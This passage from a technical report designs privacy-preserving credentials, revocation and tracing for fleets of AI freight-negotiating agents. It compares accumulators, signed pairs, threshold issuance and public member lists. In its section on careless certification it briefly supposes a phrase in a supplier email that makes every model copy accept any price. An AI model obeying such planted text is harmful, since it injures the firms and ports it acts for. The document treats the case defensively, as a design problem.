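The port can look up the bit only if the instance reveals the bit's position in the list, say 4,217. The position is the same on every visit, so the port can use it to link visits even though a zero-knowledge proof hides the signature. *On Privacy-Preserving Revocation*, a discussion of the planned Swiss electronic identity, raises this objection to combining BBS signatures with such lists.

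If the port asks the issuer about one credential instead of downloading the list, the issuer learns where and when the instance is trading. Hoepman makes this point in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?* (2024) about credentials that contain a web address for checking their status. If the port downloads the whole list, the issuer can't tell which entry it wants. Plasencia and Watanabe call this herd privacy and suggest a herd of at least 100,000 credentials, ten times as many as the freight firms have. Even a large herd does not stop two ports from comparing positions.

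The timing of a change to the list can also reveal an instance's position. If the port complains about an instance at 14:05 and a single bit changes at 14:20, the port can infer that instance's position. BMI advises issuers to update the list in batches to make tracing harder.

An instance can keep its position in the revocation list secret by proving in zero knowledge that the list does not mark its credential as revoked. Herbke, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowPath*, built such a system with European age checks in mind. The issuer publishes the root of a hash tree, a short value that fixes every entry in the list. The wallet downloads the shared data, finds its own entry, and proves that the entry matches the root and does not mark the credential as revoked. The proof must be about the same hidden credential that the wallet is presenting, or a revoked holder could use someone else's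 unrevoked entry.

In 60 test presentations on an iPhone 13 Pro, the median time from request to decision was 2.26 seconds. Herbke and colleagues also tried a tree with more branches at each node, which shortens the path between an entry and the root from 50 steps to five. Proofs took longer under matched conditions because each step needs a more complicated check. Methods designed for anonymous credentials are faster, which matters for agents that trade many times an hour.

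### Verifier-local revocation

In Boneh and Shacham's verifier-local scheme, only verifiers need updates. They check a signature against each revoked member using part of that member's key and a pairing. The freight firms could use a simpler version with a revocation handle r.

1. For each presentation, the instance picks a random group element R, computes K = R^r, and proves that r is the handle in its credential.
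2. To revoke the instance, the opener sends r to the ports.
3. A port raises R to the power of every listed handle and refuses the presentation if any result equals K.

This adds 128 bytes to a presentation. Honest instances never have to update anything, so they can go offline without affecting later presentations. The main risk is that a port that has been offline will accept any instance revoked since the port's last update.

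At a tenth of a millisecond per exponentiation, a list of 100 revoked handles adds ten milliseconds to each check, so a port that makes 167 checks a second needs nearly two more processor cores. The port can keep the time per check from growing with the list if all instances use the same R at that port during an epoch. It then computes R^r once for each revoked handle and looks up each caller's tag in a table, but it can also link an instance's presentations within that epoch.

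As with EPID's list of leaked keys, publishing r exposes the instance's past presentations. Anyone who holds the handles of members in good standing can trace those members too, even without a complaint. The opener should therefore keep the handles, and the issuer should sign them blindly.

Combining this method with short epochs removes most of its drawbacks. The list then covers only revocations in the current epoch, since instances revoked earlier can't renew their credentials. With 100 revocations a day and ten-minute epochs, the list has 0.7 entries on average. If each instance also takes a new handle every epoch and deposits it with the opener, publishing a handle exposes at most ten minutes of past deals. A port that receives the list promptly can stop a bad instance within seconds.

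### Accumulators

An accumulator is a short value that stands for a whole set. Each member has a witness, a number it uses to prove that it belongs to the set. Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare introduced accumulators, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya worked out how to remove a member without recomputing everything.

In their scheme, a manager picks two secret primes and publishes their product n and a starting number u. Each member has its own prime. The accumulator v is u raised to the product of all the members' primes, modulo n. A member's witness is u raised to the product of everyone else's primes, so raising the witness to the member's own prime gives v. A toy example uses n = 7 × 11 = 77, u = 4, and three members with the primes 13, 17 and 19.

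1. The manager computes v = 4^(13 × 17 × 19), which leaves 58 modulo 77.
2. Member 13 has the witness 4^(17 × 19), which leaves 9. It can check that 9^13 leaves 58.
3. To revoke member 17, the manager takes the 17th root of 58 and publishes the result, 60. The manager can do this because it knows the factors of 77. With a large n, nobody else can.
4. Member 13 looks for two whole numbers a and b for which 13a + 17b = 1, and finds a = 4 and b = −3. Its new witness is 60^4 × 9^(−3), which leaves 25. It can check that 25^13 leaves 60.

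Member 17 can't complete step 4, because 17a + 17b is always a multiple of 17 and so never equals 1. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya mention an earlier proposal that lacked this safeguard, so excluded members could update their data exactly as honest ones did after the group manager changed the group's key.

At the port, the instance proves in zero knowledge that it knows a prime and a matching witness for the current v, and that the issuer signed the same prime in the instance's credential. The port doesn't see the prime or the witness and learns only that the instance is still in the set.

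Every earlier scheme included a task that grew with the number of current or revoked members. Either the manager had to reissue every certificate, the member had to prove that it differed from everyone on a list, or the verifier had to test each entry. With an accumulator, the manager publishes one new value and a record, the same for everyone, of who joined or left. Members read the changes since their last update, and the verifier needs only the latest value.

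The freight firms could use a version based on pairings, which fits BBS credentials better. Its manager has a secret number m, and the witness for handle r is w = V^(1/(m + r)), where V is the accumulator. The witness has the same form as a BBS signature, so the instance can disguise and prove it in the same way. By the earlier arithmetic, this adds about 160 bytes to a presentation and one or two pairings to the port's check. When the manager removes the handle r′ and publishes the new value V′, every other instance computes its new witness as (V′ / w)^(1/(r − r′)). The revoked instance cannot do this because its own handle is r′, so r − r′ is zero.

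Suppose the issuer revokes 100 instances a day and publishes 80 bytes for each. An instance that returns after a week must download 56 kilobytes and process 700 updates, which takes about 70 milliseconds. After a month, it must download about 240 kilobytes and process about 3,000 updates, which takes about 0.3 seconds.

Operators of AI agents start new instances far more often than governments issue identity cards, so it matters whether additions also change the accumulator. Plasencia and Watanabe compare two pairing-based designs. In the 2020 design, every addition changes the accumulator's value, and all members have to update their witnesses. In the 2021 design, members only have to update after removals. If operators start 10,000 instances a day and revoke 100, the 2020 design requires about a hundred times as many updates.

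An instance that proves membership against an old accumulator value stands out from those that have updated. If only 30 instances still use the 14:00 value at 14:15, a port can narrow the caller down to those 30. To keep all instances on the same value, the manager can publish one per epoch and the ports can require it. An instance that can't reach the public record has to stop trading after the next removal. An offline port accepts instances revoked since its last update and may refuse honest instances that have already updated.

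### Signed pairs and the European wallet

In the signed-pairs method, the manager sorts the revoked handles and signs each pair of neighbours. Suppose handles run from 1 to 99 and 20, 45 and 80 are revoked. Using 0 and 100 as the ends, the manager signs (0, 20), (20, 45), (45, 80) and (80, 100). The instance with handle 30 proves in zero knowledge that it has a signature on two numbers, one below its handle and one above, without revealing the handle or either number. The instance with handle 45 cannot produce this proof because no signed pair has 45 strictly between its numbers.

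If the manager now revokes 30, it signs (20, 30) and (30, 45). The old pair (20, 45) must stop working, so every signature includes an epoch number, and the manager signs the whole list again in each epoch. With 100 revoked handles, the list has 101 signatures, which take up about 15 kilobytes and take a seventh of a second to compute. Every instance should download the whole list, because asking for one pair would reveal roughly where its handle lies.

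An instance that has been offline for a month needs only the latest list, whereas one that uses an accumulator has to work through every removal it missed. The port needs only the manager's public key and the epoch number. However, the instance has to prove that one hidden number lies between two others. With 20-bit handles and the bit-by-bit proofs described earlier, the two comparisons would add five or six kilobytes to a presentation. More compact proofs exist, but they take more work to build and check.

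The European Union has to choose among such methods for its digital identity wallet. The wallet's technical specifications now include anonymous credentials and single out four constructions for private revocation, some based on accumulators and some on signed pairs. *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues, August 2026) is the first comparison of the four on a common basis. Researchers had described the two families in terms too different to compare directly. Flamini and colleagues showed that signed pairs also fit the standard definition of an accumulator, which let them build one revocation system and plug each construction into it.

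They measured every stage of a credential's life, running the manager's part on a server and the holder's and verifier's parts on a smartphone. They took group sizes and other parameters from a live national identity scheme. None of the four constructions was best in every respect, so they described the kind of deployment each one suits.

Their results don't settle the choice for the freight firms. A national scheme has very many holders, who prove things from their phones and seldom join or leave. The firms have 10,000 instances running on servers, and each instance may trade every few minutes and last only a day. A designer would have to repeat the measurements with the firms' rates of joining, leaving and trading.

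Standards are also incomplete. *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (Lehmann, 2026) notes that every EU member state must provide a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, but that the wallet still relies on ordinary ECDSA signatures. Its overview of anonymous credential standards lists revocation with a question mark.

A separate revocation server can also let an issuer cancel a credential at any time, but trading then depends on one more machine being online. *Credential Revocation Assisted by a Covertly Corrupted Server* (Pankova and Vakarjuk, 2025) presents a design for wallets where short-lived credentials are inconvenient.

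### Withholding the next token

The port can cut off a bad instance without identifying it by requiring a new token after every deal. The instance spends a blind token when it books a slot. If it uses the slot properly, the port signs its next token without seeing the serial number. An instance that leaves the slot empty gets no new token and can't book again. This method needs no opener or revocation list, and the port can't link the instance's deals.

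The port has to judge each booking before it hands over the next token. Suppose the port needs an hour to find out whether a truck has turned up, and an instance needs to make 12 bookings an hour. The instance must then start with at least 12 tokens, and a hijacked instance can make 12 bad bookings before the port withholds anything. If the port discovers a fraud a week later, the tokens involved have already been used, and it can't tell who holds the ones that replaced them.

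Withholding also affects only the port that does it. As with credit tokens, both sides have to save enough data to finish an exchange that a crash interrupts. An instance that the port wrongly refuses can't appeal without revealing which deal it made.

The table compares the methods for 10,000 instances, ten-minute epochs and 100 revoked handles.

| Method | Manager's work per epoch | Each instance's work | Port's extra work per check | What leaks |
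|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short epochs | 10,000 signatures, 13.5 seconds | Fetch 80 bytes per epoch | None | Who is active, if instances renew only when they trade |
| Verifier-local list | Send new entries | Make a tag for each presentation | 0.1 ms per entry | Past deals of revoked instances |
| Accumulator | One new value | One exponentiation per removal | One or two pairings | Who has not updated yet |
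| Signed pairs | 101 signatures | Fetch 15 kB per epoch | 10 to 20 ms with simple proofs | Little, if everyone fetches the whole list |
| Withheld tokens | None | Fetch one token per deal | One blind signature | Nothing beyond the deal |

### Revoking a whole firm

If B loses its licence and presentations name the firm, every port can refuse firm B. If presentations hide the firm, the issuer can stop renewing B's credentials, and all 3,000 lapse within ten minutes.

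Methods based on individual handles work badly in this case. A verifier-local list of 3,000 entries would add 0.3 seconds to every check, and a busy port would need about 50 more processor cores. An accumulator could handle the load, since each remaining instance would need about 0.3 seconds to process the removals once. But the public record would show that 3,000 handles were removed together, so B's rivals could learn the size of its fleet.

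A second, very small accumulator avoids this. Each credential contains its operator's number as a hidden attribute, and the accumulator holds only the numbers of licensed operators, three in this example. Every presentation proves that its operator is still in the set. The manager can revoke B with one removal, which reveals nothing about B's fleet. If B wins an appeal, the manager can restore it with one addition and new witnesses.

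### Withdrawing the model's certification

When the certifier withdraws the model's certification, every instance is affected, so there is no need to identify particular members. The ports can refuse the model version or the issuer's public key. But the 10,000 instances also check each other's credentials, and a few will miss any announcement. Refusing renewal works without an announcement because all the credentials expire at the end of the epoch.

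Ten thousand instances acting once a second would take three million actions in the five minutes that pass on average before expiry. If the fault is serious, such as a phrase that makes every copy accept any price, the ports should refuse the model at once and rely on expiry only to stop it at ports that missed the notice.

All deployments stop together when the epoch ends. If each of the 10,000 instances makes 12 presentations an hour, the firms and the port have to find another way to handle 120,000 an hour or let the trucks wait. A certifier that knows this may hesitate to act on an early warning. It could instead renew all credentials with a narrower licence class that lets instances complete or cancel existing bookings but not make new ones. Every instance gets the same class, so the anonymity set stays at 10,000.

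The firms could also keep a second certified version ready. Signing 10,000 new credentials takes 13.5 seconds of processor time, but every instance first has to load the new weights and pass attestation again. During the change, presentations that reveal the model version divide the instances into two smaller groups. When a quarter of the instances have moved, each instance on the new version is one of 2,500 rather than 10,000, a loss of two bits of anonymity. The second version may also share the fault if the developer trained both on similar data.

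If someone steals the issuer's secret key, refusing to renew credentials does not stop the thief, who can sign credentials for any epoch. Verifiers have to stop accepting the old public key, and the issuer has to re-sign every credential with a new secret key.

### Where revocation fails

Much of the damage happens before anyone asks for a revocation. Suppose B's hijacked instance starts making bad bookings at nine o'clock, the port notices after 40 minutes, and the opener takes another 20 to trace it. With ten-minute epochs, the instance can then keep acting for another five minutes on average. At one action a second, it takes 3,900 actions in all. Shortening the epoch to one minute would prevent 270 of them, while detecting the bad bookings after ten minutes would prevent 1,800.

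A stolen key can be revoked only after someone notices the theft. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) describes binding a credential to a device as only a partial solution to cloning. Renewal can help reveal a theft if the issuer gives each instance one signature per epoch, and only on request. The thief and the honest instance will then both request it, and the second request raises an alarm. If the issuer instead sends every signature in one file to hide who is active, there is no such alarm, so the firms have to choose between detecting thieves and hiding their working hours. Neither approach catches an operator that renews once and shares the result among its own copies.

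Methods that rely on lists or accumulators also fail when the verifier's data is out of date. If a port updates its list every hour, a revoked instance can trade there for another 30 minutes on average. Herbke and colleagues let the verifier decide how recent the published root must be. Requiring a more recent root keeps out more revoked instances but also shuts out valid ones with poor connections.

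Frequent renewal can make the members of a small group identifiable. Suppose instances renew only when they have work, and a tenth of them are active in any ten-minute epoch. If the port obtains the issuer's log, one booking by an instance of firm C leaves about 100 other candidates, two linked bookings leave ten, and three leave one. With a daily log, the port needed about eight bookings. For a newcomer with ten instances, a single booking leaves about one other candidate. If the newcomer's refrigerated bookings stop on the day that one of its ten instances loses its licence, the port can also guess which instance made them.

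Revocation can't undo what the instance has already done. The booked slots stay booked and the goods may have left, so the port and the firms need a contract that settles who pays for deals made between the hijacking and the revocation. Old evidence also becomes doubtful, because a thief who copies an instance's key in June may also find its credential from March and use it to make a presentation that appears to date from March. A port that checks live callers will refuse this presentation because the epoch is wrong, but a court that sees it a year later can't tell when it was made unless the port had each presentation timestamped by an independent service on arrival.

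## When the issuer or the opener cannot be trusted

Anyone who holds the issuer's secret key can sign a credential for any software, with any licence class, in about a millisecond. The signer may be a thief, the issuer itself, or an honest issuer acting on a government's secret order. The freight firms and the port can't tell these cases apart.

### What a bad issuer can do

A dishonest issuer can secretly create a credential for an operator whose model failed certification. Suppose the honest instances make 120,000 presentations an hour and the extra member adds 12. Even if every instance called at random at a steady average rate, the hourly total would vary by about 350 either way, so the port couldn't detect the extra 12 from the total. It couldn't detect them individually either, because each one passes verification just as an honest presentation does.

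*zk-creds*, by Rosenberg, White and colleagues, makes the same point about anonymous credentials in general. Thefts of issuing keys often go undetected, and nobody can list every credential signed with a given key. Recovery means choosing a new key and reissuing every credential.

A forged credential can also name an honest firm. If the issuer signs a secret of its own together with the attribute "firm B", the port will invoice B for bookings made with that credential. B can clear itself only if the opener traces a disputed booking to an identifier for which the register holds no signature from B.

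**Tracking an operator.** The issuer could give firm C's instances a different public key from everyone else's. C's presentations would pass only under that key, so a port working with the issuer would recognise C even when the proof hides the firm. The issuer could also single out one instance with only two keys per epoch, by giving half of the instances one key and half the other, and changing the split every epoch. Each booking that the port can link to the same instance then halves the number of candidates, and 14 bookings are enough to identify one instance in 10,000. An unusual header or expiry date would work the same way.

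**Refusing rivals.** An issuer can stop all of C's trading within one epoch by refusing to renew C's credentials. If the issuer also runs a competing freight service, it could do this at a busy time and falsely blame an outage.

Even if everyone has the same key, the issuer can collude with a verifier such as a port by sharing its renewal log, as in the intersection attack on C's fruit importer.

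The table shows which guarantees still hold if the issuer or the opener is corrupt. Its entries apply when every instance generated its own secret and the scheme meets the stricter definitions described earlier.

| Guarantee | Corrupt issuer | Corrupt opener |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations don't identify an honest member | Survives, if all members have the same key | Fails |
| Nobody can frame an honest instance | Survives | Survives |
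| No presentation traces to two members | Survives | Survives |
| Every valid presentation traces to a properly admitted member | Fails | Survives, but the opener may refuse to trace |
| One instance has one vote | Fails | Survives |
| A revoked instance stays out | Fails | Survives |

A corrupt issuer therefore threatens the port more than the firms. On its own, it could produce five witnesses to a blocked terminal gate, each with a different secret and scope pseudonym.

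### Who should be the issuer

A developer that certifies its own model and issues the credentials has a financial stake in its own decisions. It earns money from each licence, so it gains by admitting instances and loses by withdrawing a certification. If it also runs instances, it competes with the firms whose renewals it controls.

A regulator has no licence income to protect, and a firm that it refuses can usually appeal. But a government can pressure its own regulator, and a port in another country may not trust the result. A consortium of A, B and C would have good reason to watch for extra members, since a rival's unlicensed fleet would hurt each firm. But the three would also share an interest in keeping out a fourth firm, so a consortium needs admission rules that an outsider can enforce.

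The roles can also be split more finely. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that credential schemes usually expect one party both to check facts about the holder and to guard a signing key, although these tasks need different skills. Different bodies can vouch for different facts. GLEIF, the foundation behind the identifier codes that companies use in financial transactions, has proposed a verifiable form of its code for payments by AI agents. McConvey (2026) reports in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that it is meant to establish who sent an agent, what the agent may do and for how long. Such a body could vouch for firm B and leave the model to the certifier, who would not need to know B's business.

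### Sharing the issuer's key

Threshold issuance splits the issuer's key among several authorities, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to issue a credential. *Coconut* (Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues, 2018) combines this with blind issuance and unlinkable presentations.

Issuing BBS signatures is hard to split among several authorities because it requires dividing by k + e, and the authorities can't each do part of the division and add up the results. Coconut builds on a different signature, by David Pointcheval and Olivier Sanders, in which the issuer has two secrets, u and v. The signature on the instance's secret x is a public element J together with J^(u + vx). This exponent uses only addition and multiplication by x, so it can be split into pieces that add up to the whole.

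The pieces come from Adi Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but a single point is consistent with any starting value, meaning the line's value at 0. Suppose there are three authorities, any two of which can issue. In toy arithmetic modulo 101, let u = 7 and v = 3. The setup hides them as the starting values of the lines 7 + 5i and 3 + 4i, and gives authority i the value of each line at i. J has exponent 1, and the instance's secret is 20.

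| Authority | Share of u | Share of v | Partial signature | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 12 + 7 × 20 = 152 | 51 |
| 2 | 17 | 11 | 17 + 11 × 20 = 237 | 35 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 22 + 15 × 20 = 322 | 19 |

The full signature is 7 + 3 × 20 = 67. The instance can compute it by extending the line back to its start from authorities 1 and 2, with 2 × 51 − 35 = 67, or from authorities 2 and 3, with 3 × 35 − 2 × 19 = 67. Both pairs give the same signature, so it doesn't show which authorities signed. Nobody has to know u or v, because the authorities can generate their shares jointly.

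Issuing a credential takes four steps.

1. The instance commits to x and hashes the commitment to get J.
2. It encrypts J^x under a temporary key of its own, and sends the result to the authorities with a proof that the commitment and the encryption contain the same x.
3. Each authority uses its shares to turn this into an encrypted partial signature, without seeing x or contacting the other authorities.
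4. The instance decrypts enough partial signatures and combines them. For each presentation, it raises both parts of the signature to a new random power.

The credential consists of two group elements, however many authorities there are. In Sonnino and colleagues' tests, checking a presentation took about 10 milliseconds, and signing a hidden attribute took about a third as long. Collecting partial signatures from ten authorities around the world took about 600 milliseconds. Presentations stay unlinkable even if all the authorities and verifiers collude.

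For the freight firms, the five authorities might be the certifier, a regulator, a port association and two representatives of the operators. If three must sign, a forger needs three keys. Suppose each authority has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of three keys being stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single issuer. The thefts won't be fully independent if all five authorities run the same software.

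The threshold also determines how many authorities it takes to block a rival. If three of five must sign, blocking firm C takes three refusals. Requiring four signatures would make forgery harder, but any two authorities could then block C. The number needed to forge and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the number of authorities.

To use short epochs safely, the authorities must include the epoch number in the hash that produces J. If they kept the same J at each renewal and changed only the epoch number, an instance could combine its signatures for epochs 1 and 2 into a valid one for epoch 3, as with BBS credentials that share the same e. It could keep doing this after the authorities had refused to renew it. In the basic scheme, replacing one authority also requires all of them to generate new keys.

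Threshold issuance protects the signing key, but a bribed certifier can still admit anyone if the authorities sign whatever it approves. Each authority should therefore check the attestation report independently, although a forged report could deceive all of them.

### One key for everyone

An issuer can track members by giving them different public keys, but only if the members don't compare keys. The certifier can publish the public key for each epoch, and the measured program in every enclave can refuse a credential issued under any other key. The firms can also exchange hashes of the key directly.

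Trade between the firms provides a further check. If the issuer gave C a separate key, C's proofs would fail whenever its instances dealt with A's or B's. The issuer could avoid this only by telling A and B to accept a second key, which would reveal that C's key was different. The rule should therefore allow one key per epoch, with a short, announced overlap when keys change. It should also cover headers and expiry dates.

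### Hiding which issuer signed

A single issuer for every country may be unrealistic. But if three national regulators license 7,000, 2,900 and 100 of the instances, a presentation that names the smallest regulator narrows the candidates from 10,000 to 100, a loss of 6.6 bits of anonymity. Mir, Bauer and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passport or driving licence, which reveals where its holder comes from. Their *Aggregate Signatures with Versatile Randomization and Issuer-Hiding Multi-Authority Anonymous Credentials* presents a scheme that lets the holder hide the issuer and combine credentials from several issuers in one compact proof.

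The port first signs the public key of every issuer it accepts. To present its credential, the instance disguises its issuer's key with a random number, then adjusts both the credential and the port's signature to match the disguised key. The port can then check that the disguised key comes from one it signed, but it cannot tell which one.

To combine credentials, the instance gets all of them under the same secret tag. It could get one for its model from the certifier and another for its operator from a body such as GLEIF, and the shared tag would prevent two instances from pooling their credentials. Mir and colleagues offer two versions of this scheme. The faster one has credentials of fixed size but depends on a trusted party that holds a secret. The other needs no such party but allows only one attribute per credential. In both, either the instance must know all the attributes and issuers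 before it requests the first signature, or each issuer must sign only once per tag. An instance that renews its credentials every ten minutes would probably need a new tag each time.

Issuer hiding helps a firm that one issuer refuses, because the firm can go to another without standing out. It also gives the port a weaker guarantee, since any accepted issuer can admit an unlicensed member and the port can't tell which one did. If each of five issuers has the same 1% yearly risk of key theft, the chance that at least one has its key stolen in a year is 4.9%. A dishonest port could undo the hiding by showing one caller a list with a single issuer, so instances should accept only a published list that is the same for everybody.

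### A public list of members

None of these measures lets anyone count the existing credentials. Rosenberg and colleagues replace the issuer's signature with a public list. An instance proves membership by showing in zero knowledge that its entry is on the list.

Each entry is a commitment to the instance's secrets and attributes. The list's manager hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. A tree of depth 14 has room for 2^14 = 16,384 entries, enough for the 10,000 instances. In an open proof that an entry belongs to the tree, the instance would supply the 14 neighbouring hashes on the way up (448 bytes), and the port would recompute the root. In the private version, the instance proves that it knows an entry's contents and a correct path to the root without revealing either, and the port needs only the 32-byte root to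 check the proof.

There is no signing key to steal, so a corrupt manager can add a member only by adding an entry that everybody can see, and an honest successor can remove it. An accumulator whose manager has a secret, as in the pairing-based version, doesn't offer this protection, because the manager can use the secret to make a witness for any handle.

Auditors compare the number of entries with the number of licences granted. If there are 10,000 licences and 10,001 entries, someone must explain the extra one. But the count alone would miss a substitution. If C pays for 1,000 licences but uses only 960, a corrupt manager could fill the other 40 places. Each entry should therefore come with evidence that justifies it. In Rosenberg and colleagues' passport example, this evidence is a zero-knowledge proof that the entry matches a government-signed passport, and the proof takes about two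 seconds to make. A freight entry could carry a proof that a licensed operator requested it, and each operator could check its own total privately with the auditor.

The proofs take more work than BBS presentations. For a list of about two billion entries, a desktop computer took 460 milliseconds to prove membership and could reuse the proof until the list changed. A presentation with a use limit, which exposes copied credentials, then took 90 milliseconds to make and 5 to check. At 167 checks a second, the port would need most of one processor core. A list of 10,000 entries would make the membership proof faster, but instances in fleets that change all day would have to redo it often. Updating the list once per epoch would limit each instance to one membership proof every ten minutes.

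A public list also reveals the total number of instances. Firm A can subtract its own 6,000 and learn that B and C run 4,000 together. With only two operators, each would learn the other's exact fleet size. If 500 entries appeared the day after C won a large contract, its rivals could guess that the new instances were C's. The manager could fill the rest of the list's 16,384 places with dummy entries and identify them only to the auditor, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor's count.

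Rosenberg and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what the list contains. Without that agreement, a corrupt manager could show the auditor a clean list and the port a list with an extra member, or give C a unique root and use it to track C. The firms, the ports and the auditor should therefore compare roots in every epoch. A blockchain would enforce agreement, but at mid-2022 prices each entry on Ethereum cost $20 to $50, or $200,000 to $500,000 for the whole group. A conventional log with several independent witnesses would be much cheaper.

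The proof system also needs a setup ceremony. If all the participants colluded, they could keep a secret value that lets them forge proofs of membership, but members' privacy would not be affected.

| Remedy | Secret admissions | Tracking by key | Refusing a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold issuance | Prevents them unless enough authorities collude | Makes it harder | Prevents it unless enough authorities collude |
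| One published key | No effect | Prevents it if everyone compares keys | No effect |
| Issuer hiding | Makes them easier, since any accepted issuer can act | Prevents it if all callers get the same list | Offers another issuer |
| Public list | Reveals them if auditors check the entries | Prevents it if everyone compares roots | No effect |

The port and the firms would gain most from threshold issuance with one published key. A public list is worth adding if the firms can accept a published total, because it is the only remedy that could reveal a forged member before it does damage.

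### What a bad opener can do

The opener's secret z opens every presentation made under its public key, and each tracing takes one exponentiation. The 10,000 instances make 2.88 million presentations a day, so an opener with the ports' records could trace a day's presentations in under five minutes on a single processor core. It would then know all three firms' fleet sizes and customer patterns.

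The firms wouldn't know if the opener decrypted a presentation, because decryption leaves no mark on it. An opener that favours firm A can also ignore complaints about A's instances or say it found nobody. An opener that is also the issuer has a particular reason to do this when the complaint concerns a member it admitted secretly.

### Sharing and checking the power to trace

The firms can divide z among several openers, as they can the issuer's key. In the earlier toy example, z was 9 and the presentation contained E1 = 4 and E2 = 56. Suppose three openers hold the shares 13, 17 and 21, from the line 9 + 4i. The first two multiply E1 by their shares and get 52 and 68. Combining these gives 2 × 52 − 68 = 36, and subtracting that from E2 gives 56 − 36 = 20, the instance's identifier. Nobody reassembles z, so the openers have to cooperate again for the next complaint.

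Each opener also proves that it used the correct share, with the same kind of proof a single opener uses to support an accusation. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) makes checking the result a separate role that anyone can take. The issuer can write to the register of members but the opener can only read it, so a corrupt opener can't add a scapegoat.

A proof of correct opening also helps against a bad issuer. If the openers recover an identifier that is missing from the register and prove they decrypted it correctly, the port has evidence that someone admitted a member improperly. The openers can no longer falsely claim that they found nobody, because they have to show what they found. They can still refuse to answer, but only if enough of them refuse together.

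These proofs don't show whether there was a good reason to open the presentation. One remedy is to require the complainant to post a hash of the presentation and of the complaint in a public tracing log before any opener acts. Each opener refuses requests that are not in the log. The firms can count the openings and demand a review if the number jumps from three a month to 3,000. After an agreed delay, the log can release the details to the firm concerned. If enough openers to meet the threshold cooperate in secret, they can trace a presentation without the log recording it. Avizheh and colleagues mention a related family, accountable tracing signatures, in which the authority must prove that it opened only specified users' signatures.

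### Tracing only after a breach

Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues (2026) tie tracing to rules that the sender accepted in advance. They designed *Lacan* for anonymous communication over the internet. Each receiver publishes a contract, a function that anyone can compute and that returns yes or no for any message. A simple contract might forbid certain words. The sender signs once per session with a signature that a trusted party can open.

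If the receiver reports a breach, the trusted party proceeds as follows.

1. It evaluates the message under the contract in force when the session began, so the receiver can't change the rules afterwards.
2. It checks that the encrypted message really decrypts to the reported text.
3. It asks the relays that carried the session whether this message passed through them, and requires a majority to confirm it.
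4. It opens the sender's signature only if all the checks succeed. If the report is false, it holds the receiver responsible instead.

The freight firms could adopt the contract without the relays, because each binding message has its own presentation. It is easy to compute from a message whether an instance has declared a cargo heavier than its licence allows, but not whether it has left a slot empty, because no message shows whether a truck arrived. The port could submit a signed record from the terminal gate, but then the gate's operator would need to be trustworthy too. Takada and colleagues also consider letting the trusted party judge such cases itself, and concede that this makes false reports harder to punish.

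After a breach, *Lacan* gives the receiver the sender's identity and a trapdoor for recognising all of that sender's signatures. This is more than the port needs, and would let it link the honest deals that an instance made before it was hijacked. The freight version should return only the firm's name. *Lacan* also relies on one trusted party by default. Takada and colleagues propose dividing that party's role among a group, more than half of whom must agree, but they have not built that version.

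### Whether to have an opener at all

The argument for having an opener is that some losses can't be prevented in advance. A hijacked instance can make costly bookings without exceeding its licence. If nobody can trace them, the port must absorb the loss or charge every firm more, and B may never learn that its instance needs repair. Takada and colleagues add that services open to abuse can't rely on network companies to identify offenders, because those companies may have no right or reason to help. Standards bodies are also interested in tracing. Flanagan reports that a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting was about tracing how agents delegate and interact.

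Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for, who in the freight example are the firms' customers. An opener meant to catch a few can expose everyone, and courts, governments and thieves will all know where to find it. If the present management promises to use it rarely, later managers are not bound by that promise. EPID's designers rejected openers for much the same reason. Scope pseudonyms, use limits and withheld tokens can stop many abuses without an opener.

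The case for an opener seems stronger for €40,000 bookings between companies, provided that no single body controls it and it names only the firm. Price enquiries cause little harm, so instances can leave the encrypted identifier out of them. The openers should include both the ports and the operators and, if possible, exclude the issuer. They should change their key every month and destroy the old shares once the period for complaints has passed, perhaps after three months. Once enough of them have destroyed their shares, no later court order or change of management can make them open the older presentations.

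### Careless certification

All these safeguards depend on the certifier's verdict being correct. Suppose the certifier tests the negotiator for a week on English contracts and misses that a certain phrase in a supplier's email makes the model accept any price. The five authorities sign correctly, the auditor counts exactly 10,000 members, and every proof is valid, even though every licensed instance has the flaw. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for passports, saying that their system guarantees nothing if the passport authority is not trustworthy.

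The usual remedies for unreliable inspectors apply. The certifier can publish its tests, pay part of the losses when a certified model fails, and take its fee from someone other than the developer. The ports can pay for a second examination. They can also compare how often each certifier's models cause trouble, but only if presentations reveal who certified the model. A scheme that hides the issuer should therefore still show the certifier.

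## Deploying the scheme: agent protocols, cost and quantum computers

Even if the issuer is honest and the certifier is careful, the freight firms still have to fit the membership proof into protocols mostly designed for agents that give a name.

### Where the proof fits in agent protocols

Instances can be identified by name inside a firm's own systems. SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, gives each running process a short-lived certificate or token, and the IETF's WIMSE group is working on ways to use such identities across systems. Otsuka and colleagues describe AIMS, a draft that applies these identities to AI agents, which was still an individual submission to the group in April 2026. Firm B could use SPIFFE names to control which of its processes may renew a credential. But a SPIFFE certificate would identify the instance at the port, so it should connect without one and prove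 its group membership inside the encrypted channel.

OAuth is the usual way to delegate access on the web. A client exchanges evidence of its authority for an access token, then shows the token with each request. That proof could conveniently serve as the evidence.

1. The instance gets a random number from the port's authorisation server and generates a temporary key pair.
2. It sends a BBS presentation whose header contains the random number, the port's name and a hash of the temporary public key.
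3. The server checks the presentation and returns an access token that works only with the temporary key. An OAuth extension called DPoP already ties tokens to keys in this way.
4. The instance signs its later requests with the temporary key, and discards the key and token when the negotiation ends.

The port can link all the requests made with one token, so no token should outlast a negotiation. Tokens should also expire when the epoch ends, or a revoked instance could keep using one. A booking still needs its own presentation over the terms of the deal, because the opener cannot trace an access token.

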